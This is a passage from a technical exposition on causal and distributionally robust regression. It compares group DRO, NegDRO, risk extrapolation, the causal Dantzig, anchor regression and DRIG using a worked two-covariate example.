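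Guo suggests that a non-zero maximin effect might have some causal interpretation, because the covariate's coefficient has the same sign everywhere. But in the running example, the regression coefficient on the symptom score is 1/(1 + v), which is positive at every v, even though the score's causal effect is zero. With enough data, the score would pass a test for a stable effect. A causal covariate can also have a zero maximin effect. If the coefficients (1, η) are causal, the second covariate affects the outcome in almost every group, but its maximin effect is zero. Wang and colleagues describe both group DRO and maximin effects as tools for prediction in new environments, not for finding the causal model.

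### Balls around the training data

The more common kind of distributional robustness considers every distribution within a distance ρ of the training distribution, and doesn't need environments. The distance can be an f-divergence, which measures how much the relative frequencies of outcomes change, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points have to move.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) object in *Causality-oriented robustness* that such a ball ignores the direction of the shifts. If the real shifts are large but all in one direction, a ball large enough to include them also includes equally large shifts in every other direction. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) add in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that some of these shifts could never arise from the mechanism that produced the data, and that a smaller ball may leave out shifts that could.

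A Wasserstein ball shows how much this matters. Suppose an adversary may move each patient's covariates, but not the outcome, by a root-mean-square distance of at most ρ. The most damaging move shifts each patient's prediction further in the direction in which it was already wrong. The worst-case risk is then

(√R(b) + ρ‖b‖)²

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The second term penalises every coefficient, whether or not the covariate is a cause. At v = 1, the best vector is exactly (0, 0) once ρ reaches about 1.58. Under ever stronger interventions, by contrast, the best vector approaches (1, 0). The difference arises because the adversary can raise a patient's exposure without making the illness worse, which no intervention on exposure could do.

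Sagawa and colleagues note that small balls instead act as a regulariser, which limits overfitting to a finite sample.

Using several datasets doesn't by itself supply the missing structure. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) places a ball around each source and protects against the distributions that lie in every ball. In its frequentist analysis, the source data have no benefit when the distance from the target to the sources is unknown. The two approaches can overlap if the distance encodes the groups, which is how *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) recovers group DRO for groups of equal size.

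### When group DRO comes close

Group DRO can get close to the causal coefficient if one observed environment is extreme enough, such as one with v = 99 in the running example, but regression on that environment alone would get just as close.

A milder environment can be enough if it breaks the link between the covariates and the noise of Y, as shuffling the symptom scores does. If the analyst observes v = 1 both with and without shuffling, group DRO returns (1, 0) exactly, while pooling the two environments gives (0.91, 0.18).

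But this relies on the noise of Y being no larger in the unshuffled data than in the shuffled data. If the noise variance were 2 in the unshuffled data and 1 in the shuffled data, the causal coefficient would have a risk of 2 in the unshuffled data. Group DRO would then use the score again to reduce that risk, and its solution would be about (0.90, 0.25).

The best-known successes of group DRO also depend on having the right groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water. They made a separate group for each combination of bird and background. One group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images, and relying on the background gives the wrong answer for these images. Ordinary training reached 63.7% accuracy on the worst group, giving every group equal weight reached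 88.0%, and group DRO reached 91.4%. Group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping, because a large network can fit every training image perfectly, and the worst-case loss is then zero whatever the network has learned.

Now suppose the groups had been two countries, with 80% of cows photographed on green pasture in one and 90% in the other, as in a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. The background is a helpful clue in both countries and in every mixture of them, so group DRO would not push a model to ignore it. Grouping by animal and background avoids the problem, but someone has to suspect the background first. These groups also aren't environments in the causal sense, because selecting observations by their outcome changes the relationship between the outcome and its causes.

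## How do negative weights make a reweighted risk recover the causal coefficient?

In the running example, every reweighted regression is equivalent to least squares in a single environment with noise variance v̄, and non-negative weights keep v̄ between 1 and 4. Negative weights remove that limit. For example, a weight of 2 on v = 4 and −1 on v = 1 gives

2R₄(b) − R₁(b) = R₇(b)

because the risk formula is linear in v and 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. Minimising this combination gives the symptom score a coefficient of 1/8 instead of 0.2, even though nobody has collected any data at v = 7.

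More generally, weights of 1 + γ and −γ imitate an environment with v = 4 + 3γ, and the minimiser has

b₂ = 1/(5 + 3γ), b₁ = 1 − b₂

At γ = 20, the imitated environment has v = 64 and the coefficient on the score is 0.015. As γ grows, the coefficient vector approaches the causal coefficient, (1, 0).

This calculation requires knowing that the environment with v = 4 is the more disturbed one and should have the positive weight. Wang and colleagues developed negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO), which doesn't require that knowledge.

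### The objective

NegDRO allows any weights that sum to 1, as long as none is below −γ:

U(γ) = {w : Σ w_e = 1, and w_e ≥ −γ for every e}

It then minimises the worst weighted sum of risks:

min_b max_{w in U(γ)} Σ w_e R_e(b)

At γ = 0 the weights can't be negative and the method is group DRO.

The inner maximum has a simple solution. For a fixed b, the sum is largest when every environment except the riskiest has the lowest permitted weight, −γ. If |E| is the number of environments, the riskiest one then has the remaining weight, 1 + γ(|E| − 1). Substituting these weights turns the objective into

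max_e R_e(b) + γ|E| × (max_e R_e(b) − average of R_e(b))

The first term is the group DRO objective. The second is a penalty on the gap between the largest risk and the average risk, which is zero only if all the risks are equal. A larger γ therefore puts more emphasis on equal risks and less on low ones, as the running example shows:

| γ | Imitated v | Coefficients | Risk at v = 1 | Risk at v = 4 | Difference |
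|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 4 | (0.800, 0.200) | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 7 | (0.875, 0.125) | 0.781 | 0.828 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 19 | (0.950, 0.050) | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 64 | (0.985, 0.015) | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.001 |

The coefficient vector in each row also minimises the worst-case risk over all v up to the imitated value, so a finite γ gives a robust predictor that is only approximately causal. γ must be about 32 to bring the coefficients within 0.01 of their true values.

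In the limit of infinite γ, NegDRO minimises the common risk among the vectors whose risk is the same in every observed environment. The causal coefficient is one of these vectors whenever the noise of Y has the same mean square in every environment. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption is weaker than requiring the whole distribution of Y given its causes to stay the same, and that it allows hidden confounders. But other vectors may also have equal risk across the environments, so the environments have to differ in ways that rule them out.

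### The part of the risk that changes

Under additive interventions, let D_e be the matrix of second moments E[δᵉ(δᵉ)ᵀ], where δᵉ is again the disturbance that environment e adds to the covariates. The diagonal of D_e holds the mean square of the disturbance to each covariate, and the other entries hold the mean products of pairs of disturbances. Wang and colleagues show that the risk is then

R_e(b) = σ² + 2h·u + uᵀ(H + D_e)u

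Here σ² is the mean square of the noise of Y, and u is b − β* multiplied by an invertible matrix that depends on how the variables affect one another. One unit of disturbance to covariate j moves the prediction away from Y by u_j. When b equals the causal coefficient β*, every u_j is zero, because a disturbance to the covariates moves the prediction and Y by the same amount. The vector h and the matrix H depend only on the noise that all environments share.

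In the running example, take v = 1 as the undisturbed state. Then u₁ = b₁ + b₂ − 1 and u₂ = b₂, and the risk is

R_v(b) = 1 − 2u₂ + u₁² + 2u₂² + (v − 1)(u₁² + u₂²)

The term −2u₂ makes the symptom score useful to least squares. It is the same in both environments, so it cancels when we subtract one risk from the other. Only the last term differs, and it can't be negative.

Reweighted regression gives b = β* + G⁻¹c, where β* is the causal coefficient, G is the weighted sum of the covariate matrices, and G⁻¹c is the bias. Negative weights, like non-negative ones, leave c unchanged, but if the environments differ enough, they can make G as large as we like in every direction. As G grows, the bias shrinks to zero.

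### When equal risk singles out the causal coefficient

Wang and colleagues define "differ enough" with a dominance condition. There must be two non-overlapping groups of environments for which a weighted average of the matrices D_e in one group exceeds a weighted average in the other in every direction. The weights within each group are non-negative and sum to 1. If M is the first average minus the second, this means uᵀMu > 0 for every non-zero u. The analyst doesn't need to know the groups or the weights.

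Under this condition, the causal coefficient is the only vector with equal risk in all environments. The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose b has the same risk in every environment. Its weighted average risk in the first group then equals its weighted average risk in the second.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The weights in each group sum to 1, so the terms in σ², h and H cancel, which leaves uᵀMu = 0.
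3. The dominance condition allows this only if u = 0. Since an invertible matrix links u to b − β*, it follows that b = β*.

The argument places no restriction on h, which is where the influence of hidden confounders appears.

The condition is simplest to satisfy when one environment disturbs every covariate more strongly than another does, as v = 4 does relative to v = 1. Two environments are then enough for any number of covariates. The condition can also hold when no environment dominates another. In an example with three covariates, the matrices D_e are diagonal, with entries (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1). The average of the first two is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which exceeds the third.

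The condition fails in Wang and colleagues' counterexample, where each of three environments disturbs a different covariate with the same strength, so that the diagonals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). By the risk formula, the three risks are equal whenever u₁² = u₂² = u₃². The coefficient vectors that satisfy this form four lines that cross at β*, so infinitely many wrong vectors have the same risk in all three environments, even though the environments together disturb every covariate.

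The same thing happens in the running example when exposure and the symptom score have separate noise variances, v₁ and v₂:

| Environments (v₁, v₂) | Vectors with equal risk | Lowest-risk vector among them |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (4, 4) | (1, 0) only | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) | (1, 0) only | (1, 0) |
| (4, 1) and (1, 4) | b₁ = 1, or b₁ = 1 − 2b₂ | (1, 1/6) and (2/3, 1/6) |
| (1, 1) and (1, 4) | b₂ = 0 | (1, 0) |
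| (1, 1) and (4, 1) | b₁ = 1 − b₂ | (1/2, 1/2) |

In the third row, one environment disturbs exposure and the other disturbs the score. The two wrong vectors each have a risk of 5/6 in both environments, lower than the causal coefficient's risk of 1. NegDRO returns one of them for every γ above 1/3, so increasing γ further doesn't help. Adding an undisturbed environment, as in the second row, solves the problem.

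Wang and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If each environment disturbs at most one covariate, and the causal coefficient is the only vector with equal risk across environments, then the dominance condition must hold. They call the condition nearly necessary because the converse covers only this kind of experiment.

For such experiments, the risk formula implies that every covariate must be disturbed in at least one environment. There must also be either an undisturbed environment or a covariate that two environments disturb with different strengths. An experiment with ten covariates therefore needs at least eleven environments if each disturbs at most one covariate.

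### When only some covariates are disturbed

In the last two rows of the table, infinitely many vectors have equal risk across environments, and NegDRO selects the one with the lowest risk. This recovers the causal coefficient in one row but not in the other.

If the environments disturb only the symptom score, equal risk requires b₂ = 0 but leaves b₁ free. The common risk is then 1 + (1 − b₁)², which is smallest at b₁ = 1. The equal-risk condition removes the symptom score, which is an effect of the outcome, from the regression, and ordinary least squares on the remaining covariate gives the causal coefficient.

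If the environments disturb only exposure, equal risk requires b₁ = 1 − b₂ but leaves the weight on the score free. Minimising the risk then gives (0.5, 0.5), the least-squares vector at v = 1. The environments must therefore disturb the effects of the outcome, but need not disturb its causes.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires a weighted average of the disturbances that is at least as large as their simple average in every direction, and strictly larger for the covariates that Y affects directly. The shared noise or the disturbances must also make the covariates vary in every direction. The dominance condition is weaker than the main theorem's, but the result relies on two assumptions that the main theorem doesn't need.

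If the environments disturb only the score, NegDRO recovers the causal coefficient only when there is no hidden confounding. Suppose an unobserved variable gives exposure a covariance of 0.5 with the noise of Y. Requiring equal risk across environments still forces b₂ to zero, but the common risk becomes 1 + (1 − b₁) + (1 − b₁)², which is smallest at b₁ = 1.5. NegDRO then returns this ordinary confounded regression slope instead of the causal coefficient of 1. When the environments disturb both covariates, equal risk also determines b₁, so NegDRO recovers the causal coefficient despite the confounding.

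The other assumption is that disturbances to the covariates that Y directly causes are uncorrelated with disturbances to the other covariates. Suppose the second environment adds the same random term, with variance 3, to both exposure and the score. The difference in risk is then 3(1 − b₁ − 2b₂)², which is zero along a line. The lowest-risk point on that line is (1/3, 1/3), where the risk is 2/3, so NegDRO estimates the effect of exposure as a third of its true value. A fixed shift in both covariates causes the same problem if the regression has no intercept, because it also disturbs them in only one direction. Independent disturbances satisfy the assumption, and so do experiments that target one covariate at a time.

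The result is useful when experiments are expensive, but it is hard to rely on in practice. It requires disturbances to every direct effect of Y, and an analyst who knew which covariates those were could leave them out instead. An analyst who doesn't know would, to be safe, have to disturb every covariate that Y might plausibly affect.

The guarantee is also much weaker. To bring the error below ε, Wang and colleagues need a γ of order ε⁻⁴, more than order ε⁻⁸ observations per environment and order ε⁻²⁰ steps of their algorithm. They say that the last two rates may not be the best possible. The running example needs a much smaller γ. With only the score disturbed, b₂ is again 1/(5 + 3γ), so the error falls in proportion to 1/γ and a γ of order ε⁻¹ is enough.

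### Why the problem is not convex, and why that does little harm

A weighted average of convex risks with non-negative weights is also convex, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill will find it. Negative weights can break this property, because the difference between two convex functions may not be convex.

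With only v = 1 and v = 4 the problem is still convex, because the objective is simply the risk at v = 4 + 3γ. The second row of the table above, with environments (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), shows what can go wrong. The vector (0, 0) lies halfway between (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the risks are:

| Vector | Risks in the three environments | Largest minus average | Objective at γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
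| (−1, 1) | 2, 5, 5 | 1 | 65 |
| (0, 0) | 2, 5, 2 | 2 | 125 |
| (1, −1) | 6, 9, 9 | 1 | 69 |

The objective is almost twice as high at the midpoint as at either end, so it isn't convex.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under the dominance condition, every stationary point (where the slope is zero) is close to β* once γ is large. An algorithm that moves downhill therefore can't stop at a stationary point far from the minimum, which can happen on such surfaces in general.

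When γ is very large, the objective is almost entirely the penalty on unequal risks. The constant and linear parts of the risk cancel from that penalty, leaving only squares and products of the entries of u. The penalty therefore grows as the square of the distance along any straight line from β*. The surface may have ridges and valleys around β*, but every straight path away from it leads uphill, so no other point can have zero slope.

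The proof turns this into a bound. Dividing the objective by 1 + γ|E| doesn't move its minimum, and gives

Φ(b) = max_w Σ (w_e − γ/(1 + γ|E|)) R_e(b)

where the weights w_e are now non-negative and sum to 1. The full multipliers, after the subtraction, sum to only 1/(1 + γ|E|).

1. The risk is quadratic, so multiplying the gradient of Φ by half of b − β* reproduces the quadratic part of Φ exactly. The constant and linear parts leave a remainder, which is of order 1/(1 + γ|E|) because that is the sum of the multipliers.
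2. Φ is a maximum over weights, so it is at least as large as its value at any particular choice of weights. The dominance condition supplies a choice for which the quadratic part is at least λ‖u‖², where λ > 0 measures how strongly the environments differ.
3. Combining the two shows that λ‖u‖² is at most half the length of the gradient times the length of b − β*, plus small remainders. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, and only the remainders are left.

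The distance from any stationary point to β* is therefore at most a constant times σ²/(λ(1 + γ|E|)). For v = 1 and v = 4, λ is 1.5, so the bound is a constant times 1/(1.5 + 3γ). The actual error in each coefficient is 1/(5 + 3γ), which has the same form.

Finding invariant solutions is difficult in general. Many earlier methods check every subset of the covariates, and 25 covariates have more than 33 million subsets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, show that the difficulty is intrinsic, since even deciding whether a non-trivial prediction-invariant solution exists across two environments is computationally hard. NegDRO avoids the search because it defines invariance differently, as equal risk, and assumes additive interventions that satisfy the dominance condition.

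### The algorithm

The objective also has a kink wherever two environments tie for the largest risk. Near β* all the risks are almost equal, so the algorithm would meet these kinks where it needs to be accurate. To smooth them out, Wang and colleagues subtract a small penalty, μ times the sum of the squared weights, inside the maximisation. When two environments are almost tied, the weight then moves gradually from one to the other instead of jumping.

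The analyst chooses γ, μ, a starting vector and a number of steps T. Each step consists of the following calculations.

1. Compute the average squared error of the current vector b in each environment's data.
2. Find the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that maximise the weighted sum of these errors minus the penalty. If μ is small and one environment is clearly the riskiest, it gets all the weight.
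3. Subtract γ/(1 + γ|E|) from every weight, which makes the weights of the less risky environments negative.
4. Multiply the gradient of each environment's error by its weight, add up the results, and move b a short distance in the opposite direction.

After T steps, the algorithm returns the vector at which the gradient was smallest.

Suppose we start the running example at (0.5, 0.5), the least-squares vector for v = 1, with γ = 20 and a negligible μ. The risks are 0.5 at v = 1 and 1.25 at v = 4, so calculation 2 puts all the weight on v = 4. Subtracting 20/41 from each weight leaves −0.49 and 0.51. The gradient is (0, 0) at v = 1 and (0, 3) at v = 4, so the weighted sum is (0, 1.54). With a step size of 0.1, the vector moves to (0.5, 0.35). The coefficient on exposure hasn't changed yet, but the next step raises it because the two coefficients no longer sum to 1.

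The theory requires shorter steps when μ is small, because the gradient then changes more abruptly near a tie. Wang and colleagues balance the two effects by setting μ in proportion to 1/√T. They also give a version without the penalty, which handles the kinks directly and converges at the same rate.

### The error bound and the price in data

Let n be the smallest number of observations in any environment and p the number of covariates. If the noise has no heavy tails, the error of the algorithm's output is, with high probability, at most a constant times

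σ²/(1 + γ|E|) + T^(−1/4) + (p/n)^(1/4)

The three terms come from using a finite γ, stopping after a finite number of steps and having finite data. The constant depends on how strongly the environments differ, and the bound doesn't give its value. An analyst can therefore use the result to see how fast the error shrinks, but not how large it is in a particular dataset.

The last term is the most restrictive. The error of an ordinary regression coefficient falls like n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. At a rate of n^(−1/4), halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

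This is because differences in risk are quadratic in the error. In the running example, a vector (1 − b₂, b₂) has a risk difference of only 3b₂². A coefficient of 0.1 on the score gives a difference of 0.03, and 0.01 gives 0.0003. Quite different vectors near β* therefore have almost exactly equal risks.

Sampling error easily hides such small differences. With 10,000 observations in each environment, the estimated difference between the causal coefficient's two risks has a standard error of 0.02. Suppose that, by chance, the sample from v = 1 makes the estimated risk of the causal coefficient, (1, 0), 0.02 higher there than at v = 4. The two estimated risks are then roughly equal for vectors where 3(u₁² + u₂²) is 0.02. NegDRO returns roughly the vector with the lowest risk among these, which is about (0.92, 0.08). The least-squares coefficient on the score at v = 1 has a standard error of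 only 0.005, but it does not estimate the causal effect.

If chance instead makes v = 4 look worse by 0.02, the difference in estimated risk is smallest close to the causal coefficient, and the error is much smaller. The slow rate comes from samples in which chance reverses the order of the two risks. A real difference in the noise of Y between the environments would have the same effect, and more data wouldn't remove it.

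The error also fell at about the n^(−1/4) rate in Wang and colleagues' simulations, which suggests that their analysis isn't overly cautious. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could reach n^(−1/2). Rothenhäusler and colleagues' method, Causal Dantzig, compares gradients instead of risks, and differences in gradient are linear in the error.

### Related methods

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) had already used negative weights in machine learning. Its minimax version maximises over weights that sum to 1 and have a lower limit, which may be negative, so it has the same objective as NegDRO. Wang and colleagues add the conditions under which the solution is causal in a linear model, and an algorithm that provably gets close to that solution.

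The other form of risk extrapolation adds a penalty on the variance of the risks to their sum. It has no kinks, which makes it convenient for gradient methods, but in the running example it approaches the causal coefficient much more slowly. The variance of the two risks is the square of half their difference. For vectors of the form (1 − b₂, b₂), the objective with penalty ρ is therefore

2(1 − b₂)² + 5b₂² + ρ(9/4)b₂⁴

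Setting its derivative to zero gives 9ρb₂³ + 14b₂ = 4. For large ρ, b₂ is close to the cube root of 4/(9ρ), so halving the coefficient on the score requires eight times the ρ, whereas NegDRO needs only about twice the γ. The variance penalty needs a ρ of about 115,000 to bring b₂ down to 0.015, which NegDRO achieves with γ = 20. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a penalty that grows as the fourth power of the error is very flat near the solution.

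In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, that the worst case may be too unlikely to be worth preparing for. They assume that observed and future environments are random draws from a common distribution. They then minimise the α-quantile of the risk, which is the level that the risk in a new environment stays below with probability α. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case risk, and setting it to 0.5 gives the median risk.

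With only a few environments, Eastwood and colleagues have to extrapolate to estimate the upper quantiles. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution of the observed risks, and its upper tail extends past the largest observed risk. The more the risks vary, the further the tail extends, so minimising a high quantile penalises unequal risks much as NegDRO does. They prove that the method finds predictors with equal risk as α approaches 1, and give conditions under which such a predictor is causal.

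The parameter α has a clearer meaning than γ, but loses it in the range where the method becomes causal. If we fit a normal distribution to the two risks in the running example, the quantile z standard deviations above the mean is the risk at v = 2.5 + 1.5z. For α = 0.975, z is 1.96 and the coefficient on the score is 0.155. Reducing the coefficient to 0.015 requires a quantile 41 standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic number of environments could distinguish that value of α from 1. For moderate values of α, the method is better understood as a way to choose how cautious a prediction should be.

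Bellot and van der Schaar also studied affine combinations of environments, whose weights sum to 1 but may be negative, as a way to make predictions robust when there are hidden confounders.

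## What is gained by matching gradients instead of risks?

NegDRO converges slowly because the difference between two risks is almost flat near the causal coefficient. The slope of that difference is much easier to detect. In the running example, the risks of the vector (0.99, 0.01) at v = 1 and v = 4 differ by only 0.0003, but the derivative of the difference with respect to b₂ is 0.06.

The gradient of the risk, the vector of its derivatives, is

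∇R_e(b) = −2E[Xᵉ(Yᵉ − b·Xᵉ)]

Two environments have the same gradient at a coefficient vector b exactly when the average product of each covariate with the prediction error is the same in both. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this property inner-product invariance, and their estimator, the causal Dantzig, finds the b for which it holds.

### Why the causal coefficient has equal gradients

At b = β*, the prediction error is η_Y, the noise in the equation for Y. To find its average product with the covariates, solve the structural equations for the covariates in terms of the noise:

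Xᵉ = C(η_X + aη_Y + δᵉ)

Here η_X is the shared noise of the covariates, a lists the direct effects of Y on them, and δᵉ is the disturbance specific to environment e. The matrix C describes how a disturbance to one covariate spreads to the others. Additive interventions leave every equation unchanged, so a and C are the same in all environments. Multiplying by η_Y and averaging gives

E[Xᵉη_Y] = C(E[η_Xη_Y] + aE[η_Y²] + E[δᵉη_Y])

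The first term in the brackets comes from hidden confounders and the second from the effects of Y on the covariates. Neither depends on the environment. The third term is zero because the disturbances are uncorrelated with the shared noise. The expression is therefore the same in every environment, however strong the confounding. The argument also holds with feedback loops, as long as the equations have a unique solution.

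The common value can be nonzero. In the running example it is (0, 1), so the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, −2) for both v = 1 and v = 4. Giving the symptom score a little weight would reduce the risk equally fast in both environments.

### The closed form

Let G_e be the matrix E[XXᵀ] and Z_e the vector E[XY] in environment e. The gradient is then 2(G_e b − Z_e), and setting two gradients equal gives a system of linear equations with the solution

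b = (G₄ − G₁)⁻¹(Z₄ − Z₁)

This is the least-squares formula with differences in place of the moments themselves. In the running example, the moments are

G₁ = [[1, 1], [1, 3]], Z₁ = (1, 2)
G₄ = [[4, 4], [4, 9]], Z₄ = (4, 5)

The differences are 3[[1, 1], [1, 2]] and 3(1, 1), so the equations are b₁ + b₂ = 1 and b₁ + 2b₂ = 1, with solution (1, 0). No tuning parameter has to go to infinity. Swapping the environments only changes the sign of both differences, so the analyst doesn't need to know which environment is more disturbed.

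With finite data, sample averages replace the expectations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal around β* in large samples if the variables have finite fourth moments and the relevant matrices are invertible. The estimate's covariance matrix is V₁/n₁ + V₄/n₄, where n_e is the number of observations and V_e is the covariance matrix of (G₄ − G₁)⁻¹Xη_Y in environment e. The analyst can estimate V_e from the residuals and form the usual confidence intervals.

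For the coefficient on the symptom score, this variance is (2 + v)/9 in the running example, which is 1/3 at v = 1 and 2/3 at v = 4. With 10,000 observations in each environment, the causal Dantzig has a standard error of 0.01, twice that of least squares at v = 1, but it estimates the true effect, 0, while least squares estimates 0.5. The causal Dantzig's error falls like n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/4) for NegDRO.

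Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with three covariates. One causes Y, the other two are effects of Y, and a hidden variable influences both Y and its cause. The noise variance of the covariates is four times as large in the second environment. From 1,000 observations per environment, they estimate the coefficients as −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, with standard errors of 0.06, 0.11 and 0.04. The true values are 0, 1 and 0.

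The method also corrects for measurement error in the covariates, if the error has the same distribution in every environment. In the earlier case, Y = 2X + noise, but the analyst sees X with an error of variance 1. If the variance of X rises from 1 in the first environment to 4 in the second, the mean square of the measured X rises by 3 and its average product with Y rises by 6. The ratio of these increases is 2, the true effect, whereas least squares in the first environment gives 1.

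### How it differs from instrumental variables

Econometricians usually deal with hidden confounders by finding an instrument, a variable that influences the covariate but has no other connection with the outcome. The environment label could serve as one. With two environments and one covariate, the instrumental-variable estimate is the difference in mean Y between the environments divided by the difference in mean X.

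In the running example all the means are zero, so this ratio is undefined. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that with one covariate, the causal Dantzig works whether the environments shift the covariate's mean or only its variance. Instrumental variables also require at least as many instruments as covariates, and two environments provide only one instrument. The causal Dantzig handles any number of covariates with two environments, but only if the matrix G₄ − G₁ is invertible.

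### When the matrix is singular

If the second environment disturbs only the symptom score, the matrix of differences is [[0, 0], [0, 3]] and the vector of differences is (0, 0). The equations then give b₂ = 0 but do not determine b₁. A fixed shift in the mean of several covariates also leaves the coefficients underdetermined, because it moves the covariates in only one direction and the matrix has rank one.

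In a real sample, random error would make the matrix invertible even here. The formula would then return an answer, but a nearly useless one, because it divides by a quantity close to zero.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this is a limit of the data as well as of the estimator. They assume that one environment is undisturbed and that the disturbances within each of the others vary in every direction among the covariates they affect. The causal coefficient is then identifiable if and only if each covariate is disturbed in at least one environment. Otherwise, at least two models with different causal coefficients fit the data equally well.

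The remaining solutions are still useful for prediction. If the environments disturb only exposure, any vector with b₁ + b₂ = 1 has equal gradients across environments. Its prediction error is (1 − b₂)ε_Y − b₂ε₂, which doesn't contain the noise in exposure, so its distribution stays the same however much exposure changes in future. In general, every solution keeps the same error distribution under new disturbances to the covariates that the training environments disturbed.

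When there are more covariates than observations, or the interventions are weak, Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose the coefficient vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that approximately satisfy the equations. This adapts the Dantzig selector, an estimator for regressions in which most coefficients are zero. It can recover the causal coefficient in some singular cases, but not in the one above. With only the score disturbed, the method would select (0, 0) and miss the effect of exposure.

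With more than two environments, the analyst can pool them into two groups or compare each one with the average of the others. Pooling reduces sampling error when the environments in a group are alike, but it may average away their differences if they contain different strong interventions.

### Which condition is more demanding

Wang and colleagues write that gradient-based methods rely on stronger assumptions than NegDRO, such as an invertible matrix or a reference environment. That fairly describes particular estimators, but it isn't true of gradient matching itself.

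Under additive interventions, the part of the risk that differs between environments is uᵀD_e u, where u measures the distance from β* and D_e is the second-moment matrix of the disturbances. If the gradients are equal, D_e u is the same in every environment, and multiplying by uᵀ shows that the risks are equal too. Gradient matching therefore identifies the causal coefficient whenever risk matching does.

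Matching gradients can give the right answer when matching risks does not. In an example from Wang and colleagues, each of three environments disturbs a different covariate, and infinitely many vectors have equal risk in all three. Matching gradients requires the vectors D_e u to be equal. Here they are (u₁, 0, 0), (0, u₂, 0) and (0, 0, u₃), which are equal only when u = 0. Gradient matching therefore gives the right answer with all three environments, but any two would not be enough.

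The same thing happens in the running example when one environment has noise variances (4, 1) for exposure and the score, and the other has (1, 4). The risk difference is 3(u₁² − u₂²), which is zero along two lines that cross at β*, but its gradient is zero only at β*.

Outside the additive model, neither condition implies the other. The table gives the population answers for four changes between environments:

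| Change between environments | Causal Dantzig | NegDRO as γ grows |
|---|---|---|
| v rises from 1 to 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Variances (4, 1) and (1, 4) | (1, 0) | (1, 1/6) or (2/3, 1/6) |
| v rises from 1 to 4; severity has an extra recording error of variance 1 at v = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| v = 1 with and without shuffled scores | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the third row, the recording error adds 1 to every risk at v = 1, so the causal coefficient no longer has equal risks. The gradients do not change, because the error is unrelated to the covariates. In the last row, shuffling reduces the average product of the score and the noise of Y from 1 to 0. This violates inner-product invariance, but the risk of the causal coefficient is still 1. Risk matching is therefore preferable for environments that randomise a covariate, and gradient matching for those that add noise to it.

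### Anchor regression

Gradient matching targets the coefficient that performs best under unlimited disturbances. An analyst who expects only moderate disturbances can instead penalise the differences between environments, and the size of the penalty determines how strong a disturbance the rule protects against.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, do this with observed variables A, called anchors, which influence the system but are not influenced by it. An anchor might be an environment label, a time period or a batch number. Their objective splits the prediction error into the part that the anchors predict linearly, P_A(Y − b·X), and the rest:

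E[(Y − b·X − P_A(Y − b·X))²] + γE[(P_A(Y − b·X))²]

At γ = 0 the method fits the data after removing everything the anchors predict. At γ = 1 it is ordinary least squares, and as γ goes to infinity it approaches the instrumental-variable estimate. The K-class estimators described earlier have the same form.

The objective equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts. If the anchors enter the structural equations through a matrix M, this set contains every shift vector s for which

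ssᵀ ⪯ γM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is not negative in any direction. The rule therefore protects against shifts in the directions the anchors already move the system, up to √γ times the typical size of those movements.

In one of the paper's examples, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and H is a hidden variable:

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

All the noise terms and H have variance 1, and the causal effect of X is 1. The anchor regression coefficient is 1 + 2/(2 + γ), which is 2 at γ = 0, 1.67 for least squares (γ = 1) and 1.29 at γ = 5. When a fixed shift of 1.8 replaces A, the expected squared error is 5 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression with γ = 5. The best γ for this shift is 1.8², or 3.24, which gives a coefficient of 1.38 and an error of 4.24. Under this shift, an analyst who knew the causal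 effect exactly would predict worse with it than with anchor regression at a suitable finite γ.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also let the anchors act directly on Y or on the hidden variables. The causal coefficient is then no longer identifiable, but the worst-case guarantee still holds. In an example where the future shift acts on the hidden variable, the causal coefficient predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift strength.

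With environment labels as anchors, anchor regression penalises only differences in the average residual between environments. All the means are zero in the running example, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression returns the pooled answer, (0.71, 0.29), for every γ.

### DRIG

Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), the method of Shen and colleagues, uses changes in variance as well as in means. For a given b, let R_ref(b) be the lowest risk in any observed environment, and let the weights ω_e be non-negative and sum to 1. DRIG minimises

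R_ref(b) + γ Σ ω_e(R_e(b) − R_ref(b))

The theory assumes that one environment, the reference, is the least disturbed. Its matrix of noise second moments, S_ref, must satisfy S_ref ⪯ S_e for every other environment e. The reference then has the lowest risk for every b.

The robustness theorem states that DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all noise distributions whose second-moment matrix S satisfies

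S ⪯ S_ref + γ Σ ω_e(S_e − S_ref)

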